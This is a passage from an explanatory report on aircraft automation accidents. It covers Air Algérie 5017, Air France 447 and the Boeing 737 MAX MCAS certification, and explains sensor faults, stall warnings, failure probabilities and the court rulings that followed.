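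In 2004 a Boeing safety board reviewed two cases from the previous year in which the mode had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that there was no safety problem because pilots had enough warnings to step in and a false height was very unlikely below 500 feet. Crews in later incidents did recover, which supports the first reason. However, in the four similar incidents that the Dutch Safety Board learned of after the crash, the aircraft were already on the glide path in stable approaches, so a loss of thrust would have stood out. On flight 1951 it looked like a normal part of the descent.

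In 2004, Boeing added a warning to the guide that airlines use before departure. If a radio altimeter was out of order, crews were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. The rule did not cover a failure in flight. Boeing told the Board that an in-flight checklist requires an alert that identifies the failure, and this failure produced none. That is a reasonable objection to a checklist, but Boeing could still have told pilots which altimeter the autothrottle used. The Board thought Boeing should have sent airlines a bulletin.

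### Air Algérie 5017: too little thrust at cruising altitude

Air Algérie flight 5017 crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people on board. The Spanish company Swiftair operated the aircraft, an MD-83, for Air Algérie between Ouagadougou, in Burkina Faso, and Algiers. It had reached 31,000 feet at night, and the crew had changed course several times to avoid a storm. According to SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*, the aircraft was in cloud. The autopilot was holding the altitude and the autothrottle was holding the Mach number.

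The MD-83's autothrottle uses the engine pressure ratio (EPR) as its measure of thrust. This is the pressure at the engine's exhaust divided by the pressure at its inlet:

EPR = p_exhaust / p_inlet

To hold a speed, the autothrottle adds thrust when the aircraft slows, but it stops adding thrust once the EPR reaches a limit that protects the engine. If ice blocks the inlet sensor and makes it read too low, the computed EPR is too high, and the autothrottle stops adding thrust too early.

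For example, suppose the true pressures are 40 kilopascals at the inlet and 72 at the exhaust. The EPR is then 1.8, below an assumed limit of 1.9. If the iced sensor reads 36 kilopascals, which is 10 per cent too low, the computed EPR is 2.0. The autothrottle then applies its limiting rule and reduces thrust until the exhaust pressure is 68.4 kilopascals. The computed EPR is now 1.9, but the true EPR has fallen to 1.71.

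According to the investigation's findings, as listed by the Aviation Safety Network, the engine anti-icing was not on and the inlet sensors became blocked, probably with ice crystals. The resulting EPR values caused the autothrottle to limit thrust to less than the aircraft needed to stay at 31,000 feet. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to hold the altitude, as happened at Amsterdam. According to BEA, the speed dropped from 290 to 200 knots in about five and a half minutes. At 200 knots, the wing needed about 2.1 times the lift coefficient to produce the same lift, and the aircraft stalled.

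The crew reacted late to the falling speed and the false EPR values. The investigators thought that avoiding the storm and trouble communicating with air traffic control might have distracted the crew. The pilots then did not respond to the stick shaker, the stall warning or the shaking that precedes a stall, and did not make the control movements needed to recover.

Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems* reports that the cockpit voice recorder was faulty and damaged, so BEA could not fully explain the crew's actions. The agency called for wider anti-icing protection, better procedures and better training.

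### The conviction of Swiftair

On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000, the maximum. According to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), the court held that the company had trained the crew negligently and that this had certainly contributed to the accident. The judges found that the crew had not known how to react to avoid it. Prosecutors had asked for the maximum at the trial in March.

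Swiftair's lawyers argued that the case went against a decision by the Spanish courts to drop proceedings over the same crash, but the court rejected the argument. Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of an association of victims' families, welcomed the verdict and said Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

The court's grounds match the later part of the investigators' account, in which the pilots had several minutes and several warnings but did not recover. These grounds do not establish that the autothrottle was well designed, because the court was judging an airline's training, and negligence can contribute to an accident that also has a technical cause. The missing voice recording makes it harder to say how much difference better training would have made. Still, an airline can expect that its crews will sometimes have to recover from a loss of speed,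 whatever the cause.

### How the three cases compare

| | F-35A, Eielson | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Air Algérie 5017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False indication | Weight on the wheels | Height of −8 feet | Engine pressure ratio at its limit |
| True situation | Airborne with frozen struts | About 2,000 feet up | Too little thrust for level flight |
| Rule selected | Ground control law | Idle thrust for touchdown | Limit on thrust |
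| Time the crew had | Seconds before control was lost | About 85 seconds to the stall warning | About five and a half minutes to the stall |
| Contradicting evidence | Altitude | Right radio altimeter and pressure altimeters | Falling airspeed and engine rotation speed |

The F-35 pilot could tell at once that something was wrong, but he was too low to do much except eject. The airline pilots had more time and could simply disconnect the autothrottle and push the thrust levers forward, but they had trouble noticing the problem because the autopilot raised the nose to keep each aircraft at the right height as it lost speed. Pilots flying by hand would have had to pull back harder and harder, and might have noticed sooner.

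Each aircraft had other data that could have exposed the false reading, but the check needed was different in each case. On the F-35, the weight-on-wheels sensors all agreed, but comparing them with height above the ground would have revealed the error. Checking speed alone might not have been enough, because the second touch-and-go was deliberately fast and a jet can briefly be on the runway at high speed. On the MD-83, a computer could have compared the EPR with the engine's rotation speed, which does not depend on the inlet pressure sensor.

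The check was simplest at Amsterdam, because the two radio altimeters differed by about 2,000 feet when the throttles closed. Since 2006 Boeing had been fitting new 737s with software that compared the two heights and allowed the landing mode only if they were within 20 feet of each other. Turkish Airlines had twelve aircraft with this function, but the one that crashed had an older autothrottle from another manufacturer. About 1,200 aircraft with that autothrottle could not use the new software. In tests for the Dutch Safety Board, a false height could still sometimes start the landing mode on the newer system. That system also accepted heights that the altimeter had marked as not computed, which its designers had not intended.

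## Air France 447: automation that rejected its data and handed over control

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, causing its airspeed readings to fall sharply. Unlike MCAS, which kept acting on a false reading, the A330's computers detected the fault within about two seconds, stopped using the airspeeds and handed control to the pilots. The aircraft lost its autopilot and stall protection as a result, and the co-pilot at the controls then stalled it, although its engines and control surfaces were working normally.

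### How ice blocked heated probes

The BEA found no malfunction in the computers that control the probe heaters. Ice crystals probably entered the pitot tubes faster than the heaters could melt them and the drain holes could let the water out. The pressure inside fell towards the static pressure, so the computed airspeeds dropped.

The A330 met the certification rules in force when Airbus applied for its certificate, but those rules did not cover this kind of icing. They required protection against supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing point and freezes on contact, in clouds up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet in air at roughly −43 °C, about 11 degrees warmer than standard. The BEA thought there was unlikely to be much supercooled water at that height.

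### How the computers rejected the airspeeds

Two groups of computers checked the three airspeeds separately. The flight management computers, which run the autopilot, reject an air data unit that differs too much from the other two and need at least two valid units to work.

The primary flight control computers normally use the median of three measured airspeeds. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and change the control law. They also change the law if the speed they calculate from these measurements falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

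This last check matters when several probes ice up together. Suppose the true speed is 275 knots and the three units compute 275, 120 and 90. The median is 120, so the vote selects a false value. But to lose 30 knots in one second, an airliner would have to decelerate at 1.5 g or more, which it cannot do in cruise without hitting a violent gust. The check can therefore detect an error shared by several probes if the error appears suddenly.

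On flight 447, the speed reading from unit 2 fell first. At 2:10:04 UTC the reading from unit 1 fell too, for less than a second. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers changed from normal law to alternate 2, a version of alternate law. Three seconds later the reading from unit 3 fell, and the autothrust disconnected. The control law did not change again before the crash, so about a minute of icing removed the stall protection for the rest of the flight.

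### From normal to alternate law

| | Normal law | Alternate 2 law |
|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | Commands a load factor (lift divided by weight) | The same |
| Stick left or right | Commands a rate of roll | Moves the ailerons and spoilers directly |
| Angle of attack | The computers keep it below the stall angle | No limit, but a stall warning sounds |
| Other limits | All in force | Fewer in force |

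The aircraft still largely maintained its pitch without pilot input, and the computers kept trimming the stabiliser automatically. According to a BEA simulation, the A330 would have rolled gradually if the pilot had left the stick alone, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

Roll was harder to control. A gust tipped the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected, and the stick now controlled roll more directly than the pilot was used to. He moved it almost from one stop to the other. According to the simulation, his inputs caused the rolling that followed and most of the pitching.

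The pilots also lost the marker on the speed scale that shows where the stall warning will start, because it disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data. The A330 did not display angle of attack to its pilots.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying. He was 32 and had about 2,900 hours, 800 of them on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The co-pilot in the left seat was 37 and had about 6,500 hours. At 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid a storm on the weather radar, and slowed to about Mach 0.8.

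| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:16 | The co-pilot on the left says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11 degrees |
| After 2:10:25 | He asks his colleague several times to descend. The nose comes down, but the aircraft keeps climbing |
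| 2:10:36 | The left display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | At about 37,500 feet the stall warning starts again. The pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
| 2:10:57 | The angle of attack reaches about 10 degrees, enough for heavy shaking |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:37 | The co-pilot on the left takes control, and his colleague almost immediately takes it back |
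| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the aircraft is at 35,000 feet with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning returns |
| About 2:13:47 | Both co-pilots move their sticks at the same time |
| 2:14:17 | The ground-proximity warning sounds |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends |

The climb from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet caused the stall by slowing the aircraft. At 185 knots, a wing needs about 2.2 times the lift coefficient it needs at 275 knots to produce the same lift.

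At 2:10:49 the crew had nearly recovered, with the nose pitched up a little over 6 degrees, the angle of attack just under 5 degrees and the roll under control. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and the pilot pulled back instead of pushing forward. Over the next minute the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

The original fault had gone by about 2:11:06, when every airspeed display was correct. About half a minute later the speeds became invalid again, this time because of the stall. The pitot probes point forwards, and the air was now reaching them from far below.

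The aircraft's attitude gave little sign of this. In the last second of flight, its nose was 16.2 degrees above the horizon, as it might be in a steep climb. But the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots) with a ground speed of 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. If wind is ignored, its angle of attack (α = θ − γ) was about 61 degrees.

The A330 has another control law for extreme attitudes, which switches off the automatic trim, but this law did not activate. With all three air data units rejected, only readings from the motion sensors could have triggered it, and these never met the conditions.

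### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The warning computer uses the highest valid angle of attack, so that one sensor reading too low cannot hide a stall. Its logic, simplified, is:

```
if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots:
    treat all angles of attack as invalid
    no warning
else:
    alpha = highest valid angle of attack
    limit = threshold(highest valid Mach number)
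    sound the warning if alpha > limit
```

The 60-knot rule is meant to prevent false warnings when the aircraft is moving too slowly for the airflow to align the vane. But it relies on measured airspeeds, which fell below 60 knots in the stall although the aircraft was moving much faster. Even in the last second, its forward and downward speeds combined to about 150 knots.

The stall warning therefore stopped just after the captain entered the cockpit, when the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the pilot pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

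It is less clear how much the 60-knot rule affected the crew. The stall warning returned ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA found a correlation with the pilot pulling the nose up in two cases, so pulling up did not consistently silence the warning. The pilots never mentioned the warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The rule also cannot explain why they failed to react to the warning's first 54 seconds, when it was working properly. The rule mattered most for the captain, who entered the cockpit just as the warning, the clearest sign of a stall, stopped.

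The ice had already interfered with the stall warning. A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, so the warning threshold falls as the Mach number rises. When all three probes iced up, the computed Mach numbers were far too low, so the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculated that the second brief warning, which lasted less than half a second, should have continued for about two seconds more and then sounded again between 2:10:17 and 2:10:19. The pilots heard only two short bursts, which were correct but easy to dismiss as false alarms.

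### The flight director and the other displays

The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows how far to raise or lower the nose to follow the selected flight path. Pilots use the flight director for most of a flight and are in the habit of following it.

On flight 447 the bars disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeeds. But the crew did not switch the flight director off, so the bars returned whenever two air data units seemed valid again. They came back in a mode that holds a vertical speed:

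- From 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute.
- From 2:10:42, apart from a gap of four seconds, it was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The bars stayed on display until 2:11:40.

The second period covered nearly all of the 54-second stall warning. As the aircraft began to fall, the flight director bars indicated more nose-up to restore the climb, although the correct response to the stall warning was to lower the nose. The recordings do not show whether the pilot was following the bars, but if he was, pulling back would have looked correct to him.

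Restoring the flight director bars automatically was a poor design for this situation because two speeds that agree may both be wrong, as they were in some earlier icing events. Even if the speeds are correct, the old target may be unsuitable. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed called for crews to switch the flight director off, but this helps only if the crew starts the procedure.

Several other indications could have encouraged the pilot to pull up. The icing made the altitude shown on the main displays drop by 300 to 350 feet, because the computers correct it using the Mach number. This looked like a small descent just as he took control. Around the time of the long stall warning, an arrow on the right-hand display also indicated acceleration, possibly strong. The arrow extrapolates from recent speeds, and the computed speed had jumped because the right-hand probe had thawed.

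A pilot who thinks the aircraft is going too fast will tend to raise the nose. The BEA notes that pilots learn to regard overspeed as a serious danger and do not practise flying well beyond the limit. Drag rises so steeply on a modern airliner that it is extremely unlikely to reach a destructive speed. This makes the pilot's inputs easier to understand, though it does not prove what he was thinking.

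### The procedure that nobody used

If false airspeed readings endanger the flight, the crew is supposed to set a safe pitch and thrust from memory. At flight 447's altitude, the prescribed pitch was 5 degrees. The crew then switches off the automatic systems and looks up more exact values in a table. The method works without an airspeed reading because a given combination of pitch and thrust produces a predictable speed.

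All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous year or so. But the cockpit's fault display did not show the procedure for it, so they had to recognise the problem and choose the procedure themselves. Meanwhile, the display filled with messages about the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust. The co-pilot on the left correctly said that they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law. He then read out other messages in no clear order, and neither pilot mentioned the procedure.

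Other crews had done much the same. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise:

- The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen. In twelve, the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight.
- The stall warning sounded in nine.
- The longest continuous loss of a valid airspeed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds.
- No crew applied the memory items or the full procedure, as far as the recordings and the pilots' accounts show. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed.
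- Two crews re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeeds agreed but were wrong.
- All the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

The procedure was clearly not working as Airbus intended, since none of the thirteen crews on these flights used it. But they kept control, mostly by holding a normal cruise attitude or descending a little, so a crew could survive the fault with basic flying.

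An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in November 2003, when at least two of its probes iced up and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them fully. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10. But the pilots pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The first reaction on flight 447 was therefore not unique, and the two flights ended differently because their pilots responded differently to the stall warning.

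### The probes and the decision not to require new ones

Airbus learned of sixteen cruise incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes. Nine happened in 2008, and nobody could explain the increase. Each time, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. It continued to classify the fault as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", reasoning that crews had a procedure and training for it. Under that classification, Airbus did not have to report the incidents to EASA.

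In September 2008 France's civil aviation authority forwarded EASA a letter from the head of the airline Air Caraïbes, who had decided to replace the probes on all his A330s after two losses of airspeed data. The authority asked whether EASA would make the replacement compulsory. That December Airbus presented seventeen cases to EASA and proposed that fitting the new probe remain a recommendation. On 30 March 2009 EASA wrote that the situation did not justify a mandatory change.

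Air France began to modify its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb.

It is uncertain whether the newer probe model would have prevented the accident. Airbus had at first recommended it partly for its performance in icing, but removed this advantage from a revised version of the recommendation. After the crash, EASA ordered operators of A330s and A340s with probes from the French manufacturer Thales to remove the older model and fit at least two probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich.

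The BEA made 41 safety recommendations. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, they called for better initial and recurrent training, clearer cockpit indications and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. De Vries (2026) writes in *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* that airlines have since made unreliable airspeed and manual flying in degraded control laws a standard part of recurrent training. Manufacturers also changed the stall procedure in 2010, so that pilots lower the nose first and then adjust the thrust. Flight 447 had full thrust for much of the stall, which did not help while the nose stayed up.

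### Acquittal in 2023, conviction in 2026

Airbus and Air France stood trial in Paris in 2022 for involuntary manslaughter, and both denied the charge. Another Paris court convicted Swiftair of the same offence in September 2026.

The criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France on 17 April 2023, although it found that both had been negligent. Airbus's faults included how it handled the older probes and the information it gave airlines, and Air France's concerned how it had informed its pilots. French law requires the causal link between the fault and the deaths to be certain, and the court held that it was at most probable in this case.

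The prosecution appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. The offence requires the causal link to be certain, so the judges must have accepted that it was, where the first court had not. Any further appeal goes to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts.

The question that divided the two courts is hard because each alleged fault has a different connection to the crash. The icing was a cause, since the autopilot would have stayed on without it, but that does not establish that the newer probe model would have stayed clear of ice in the same cloud. The case on information and training seems stronger. Airbus's classification of the fault depended on crews using a procedure, and by 2009 the incidents showed that crews were not using it. Pilots who knew about those incidents would have had a better chance of recognising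 the fault at 2:10:05.

In the companies' favour, thirteen other crews had kept control with the same procedure and similar training. The co-pilot also kept pulling back after the airspeeds had returned. Better training would probably have changed this, but it is hard to be certain because the crew did not respond to a stall warning for 54 seconds. The BEA's investigations do not assign blame or liability, and its list of causes includes both the loss of consistent airspeeds and the crew's inputs without ranking them.

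### Heathrow, 6 July 2026

A British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf had two stall warnings on its approach to Heathrow on 6 July 2026. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has classified the event as a serious incident. According to its short summary, which BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways* also relays, one air data unit failed and triggered the first warning. The crew flew in alternate law and declared PAN, an urgency call one level below Mayday. The second warning sounded at 3,000 feet, and the crew made what may have been an abrupt recovery manoeuvre. They upgraded the call to Mayday and landed without further trouble.

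The German report *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026) places the first approach on Heathrow's runway 27L. De Vries adds that the crew broke off the approach and held before trying again, and that nobody was hurt. Other accounts say the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery, but this figure does not come from the investigators. By the end of July, the AAIB had not named a cause or said that the aircraft stalled.

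Both warnings may therefore have been false. If the A320's warning computer uses the highest valid angle of attack, as the A330's does, one unit that reads too high can trigger a warning even when the other two are correct. On flight 447 the warnings were true, and the crew did not act on them. Many pilots in the earlier icing events had also thought their stall warnings inconsistent with the situation. True and false warnings sound the same, and in alternate law the computers no longer prevent a stall if the pilots judge wrongly. A crew can lower the nose at little risk at 38,000 feet even if the warning is false, but an unnecessary recovery at 3,000 feet uses up height that the aircraft may need.

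## What safety assessments assumed about sensors and pilots

Manufacturers have to show regulators how badly each failure of an important system would affect the flight, and how often it is likely to happen. The estimate of severity often depends on what the pilots are expected to do. Before the Air France crash, Airbus had rated the loss of airspeed data as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it expected crews to follow a procedure. Boeing made a similar judgement about MCAS.

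### Severity ratings and permitted probabilities

A failure condition is a malfunction considered together with its effect on the aircraft. Engineers list these conditions in a functional hazard assessment and rate the severity of each. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Rating | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
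| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to do its tasks accurately or completely | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 10⁻⁹ |

The definitions come from KNKT's summary of an industry standard, SAE ARP4761. KNKT also gives the limits for the three most severe ratings. The limit for minor failures comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), for which specialists from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities examined the MAX's certification. The FAA circular in force at the time dated from 1988 and had no separate "hazardous" rating. KNKT gives the circular's limit for major failures as 10⁻⁷, but KNKT judged MCAS on the four-step scale.

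A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year flies 4 million hours a year in total. The limits would allow that fleet to have a given major failure 40 times a year, a given hazardous failure once every two and a half years, and a given catastrophic failure once every 250 years. Because the limits apply to each failure condition separately, serious failures of all kinds combined can happen more often than this.

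The rating also determines how much analysis a manufacturer has to do. For conditions rated hazardous or catastrophic, engineers examine the effects of each component's possible failures and draw a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A condition rated major generally requires neither analysis.

### Qantas 72 was within the limit

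The Australian investigators classed the effect of the Qantas 72 failure, which injured 119 people, as hazardous. Even so, they found that the flaw in Airbus's angle-of-attack rule was within the probability permitted for that rating. One dive in 28 million flight hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly a third of the limit.

However, a single event is weak evidence of a rate. If such failures occur at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the upper end is twice the limit. The investigators could also calculate their estimate only after the accident. Airbus had not fully considered in its original safety assessment what frequent spikes from one air data unit could do, so it could not have estimated how often they would cause a dive.

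### How Boeing rated MCAS

Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, with pilots in a full-motion simulator. At that stage MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, a seventh of the 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available. Boeing rated an unintended movement of this size as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions an airliner meets in ordinary flight. It rated the same movement as hazardous in the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres such as a steep, tightening turn.

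Flight tests then showed that the MAX needed more help at low speeds. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, while at high Mach numbers it stayed close to the original figure, at 0.65 degrees. Boeing left the rating unchanged because it reasoned that high speed was the more severe case and that little had changed there.

This argument is plausible for a single activation, because a given stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed, but it is much weaker for repeated activations. Starting from neutral, MCAS would have needed seven uncorrected commands of 0.6 degrees to reach the nose-down limit, but only two of 2.5 degrees. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that they were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim the aircraft back each time.

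It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the larger movement. According to KNKT, Boeing said pilots had tried the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it minor. But KNKT itself found that the simulator tests never included a movement of 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's documented safety analysis also wasn't updated as the design changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values, and found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after that revision. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the 767.

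The FAA was poorly placed to notice flaws in the assessments because Boeing described MCAS in fragments across several documents and did not update some of them when it expanded the function. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of 45. The agency at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

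### Why the rating allowed one sensor

Because Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", it did not have to draw a fault tree for that failure. A fault tree would have shown that one false angle-of-attack reading could by itself cause the stabiliser to move. KNKT concluded that Boeing could have considered a second sensor input but that the "major" rating did not require one.

The 737's service record also made one sensor look adequate. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures. That rate, about one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), is a hundred times lower than the limit for a major failure, close to the limit for a hazardous one, and a hundred times higher than the limit for a catastrophic one. The largest mistake was therefore in the severity rating, more than in the estimate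 of how often sensors fail.

That estimate may have been too optimistic as well. KNKT assumed that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. With two sensors per aircraft and one failure, this gives a rate of 10⁻⁶ per sensor hour, ten times the limit for a hazardous failure. One failure is again too few for a reliable estimate, but at the older record's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was only 0.05. In addition, the Lion Air sensor was faulty because of a repair, and past failure rates are a good guide only if maintenance quality stays the same.

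For the hazardous rating in the operational envelope, Boeing used a different calculation. It multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope. An MCAS failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would then meet the limit:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant to support this kind of safety calculation.

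Sources disagree about whether relying on a single sensor broke FAA rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic majority's staff, notes that Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with regulations. It concludes that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. But the committee's fact sheet (2020) says that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Republicans on the committee called the majority's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

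KNKT cites a rule requiring that probable malfunctions of a flight control system have only minor effects and that pilots be able to counter them readily. On that reading, compliance depended largely on how pilots would respond.

### When two sensors share a cause

Boeing analysed some double failures of the 737's air data system, including the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other. According to KNKT, Boeing treated the two failures as independent events, and their combined probability was below the limit for a catastrophic failure.

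The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had analysed only this worst case and had not separately examined a single false reading. The worst case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single sensor failure is far more likely than a double one, and MCAS had made single failures much more dangerous.

The assumption of independence can also be badly wrong, as the frozen and misaligned sensors on the Airbuses and the Superjet showed. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is

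λ² = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that a fraction β of each sensor's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both. The probability becomes

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

With β = 5 per cent, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the second about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5,000 times the figure for independent failures. The pair would no longer meet even the limit for a hazardous failure.

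Adding a third sensor barely helps if the shared cause disables all three. The probability of three independent failures is only 10⁻¹⁵, but the probability of a shared failure stays at 5 × 10⁻⁷. More reliable sensors don't help much either, since halving the failure rate λ only halves the probability of a shared failure.

For the pair of sensors to meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, no more than about one failure in 11,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers would need to examine tens of thousands of sensor failures to show this from service records, which would be very hard. They have to argue from the design instead, for example by showing that the sensors differ in type, location or maintenance schedule.

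### Could pilots respond within seconds?

Boeing told US investigators that it made four assumptions about pilots when it assessed MCAS, as the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports:

- Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They will not need exceptional skill or strength.
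- They will act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- They will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Under that guidance, test pilots waited a set time before responding to a simulated fault, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. Manufacturers came to treat these four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it moves it 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

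The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. It traced the three-second figure to a period decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none.

The Lion Air recordings allow a direct comparison, because they cover both the accident flight and the flight from Denpasar the evening before:

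| Response | Assumed | Flight from Denpasar | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pull or other correction | Within 3 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Nose-up trim at the first activation | Promptly | Not stated | After 10 seconds |
| Nose-up trim at the second activation | Promptly | Not stated | After 8 seconds |
| Recognising a runaway stabiliser | From memory | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never |

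The pilots reacted within three seconds, but mostly by pulling on the column. KNKT explains that they were responding to the growing force on it rather than to MCAS itself. Pulling back worked at first, so their delay in trimming was understandable. The guidance was right about their first reaction, but Boeing had also assumed they would then trim until the force was gone. On Ethiopian 302, the captain first trimmed about three seconds after the first MCAS movement ended.

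MCAS paused between commands, so an activation did not look much like the runaway that pilots had trained for, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. The noise of the stick shaker may also have covered the sound of the trim wheel turning, one of the cues Boeing relied on.

KNKT also notes that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a crew that fails to respond properly will lose the aircraft, then

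P(crash) = P(sensor failure) × P(crew fails to respond)

If sensors failed at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, crashes would stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if crews failed to cope no more than once in 100 cases. If sensors failed at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000. Two of the three crews that met the fault on the MAX lost the aircraft. Three flights are a small sample, but if crews failed only once in 100 cases, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about one in 3,400.

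Simulator evidence also suggested that pilots respond more slowly than assumed. The House Transportation Committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), who found that active airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the FAA assumed in its guidance, even when they expected the event. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

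### Simulator tests without the alarms

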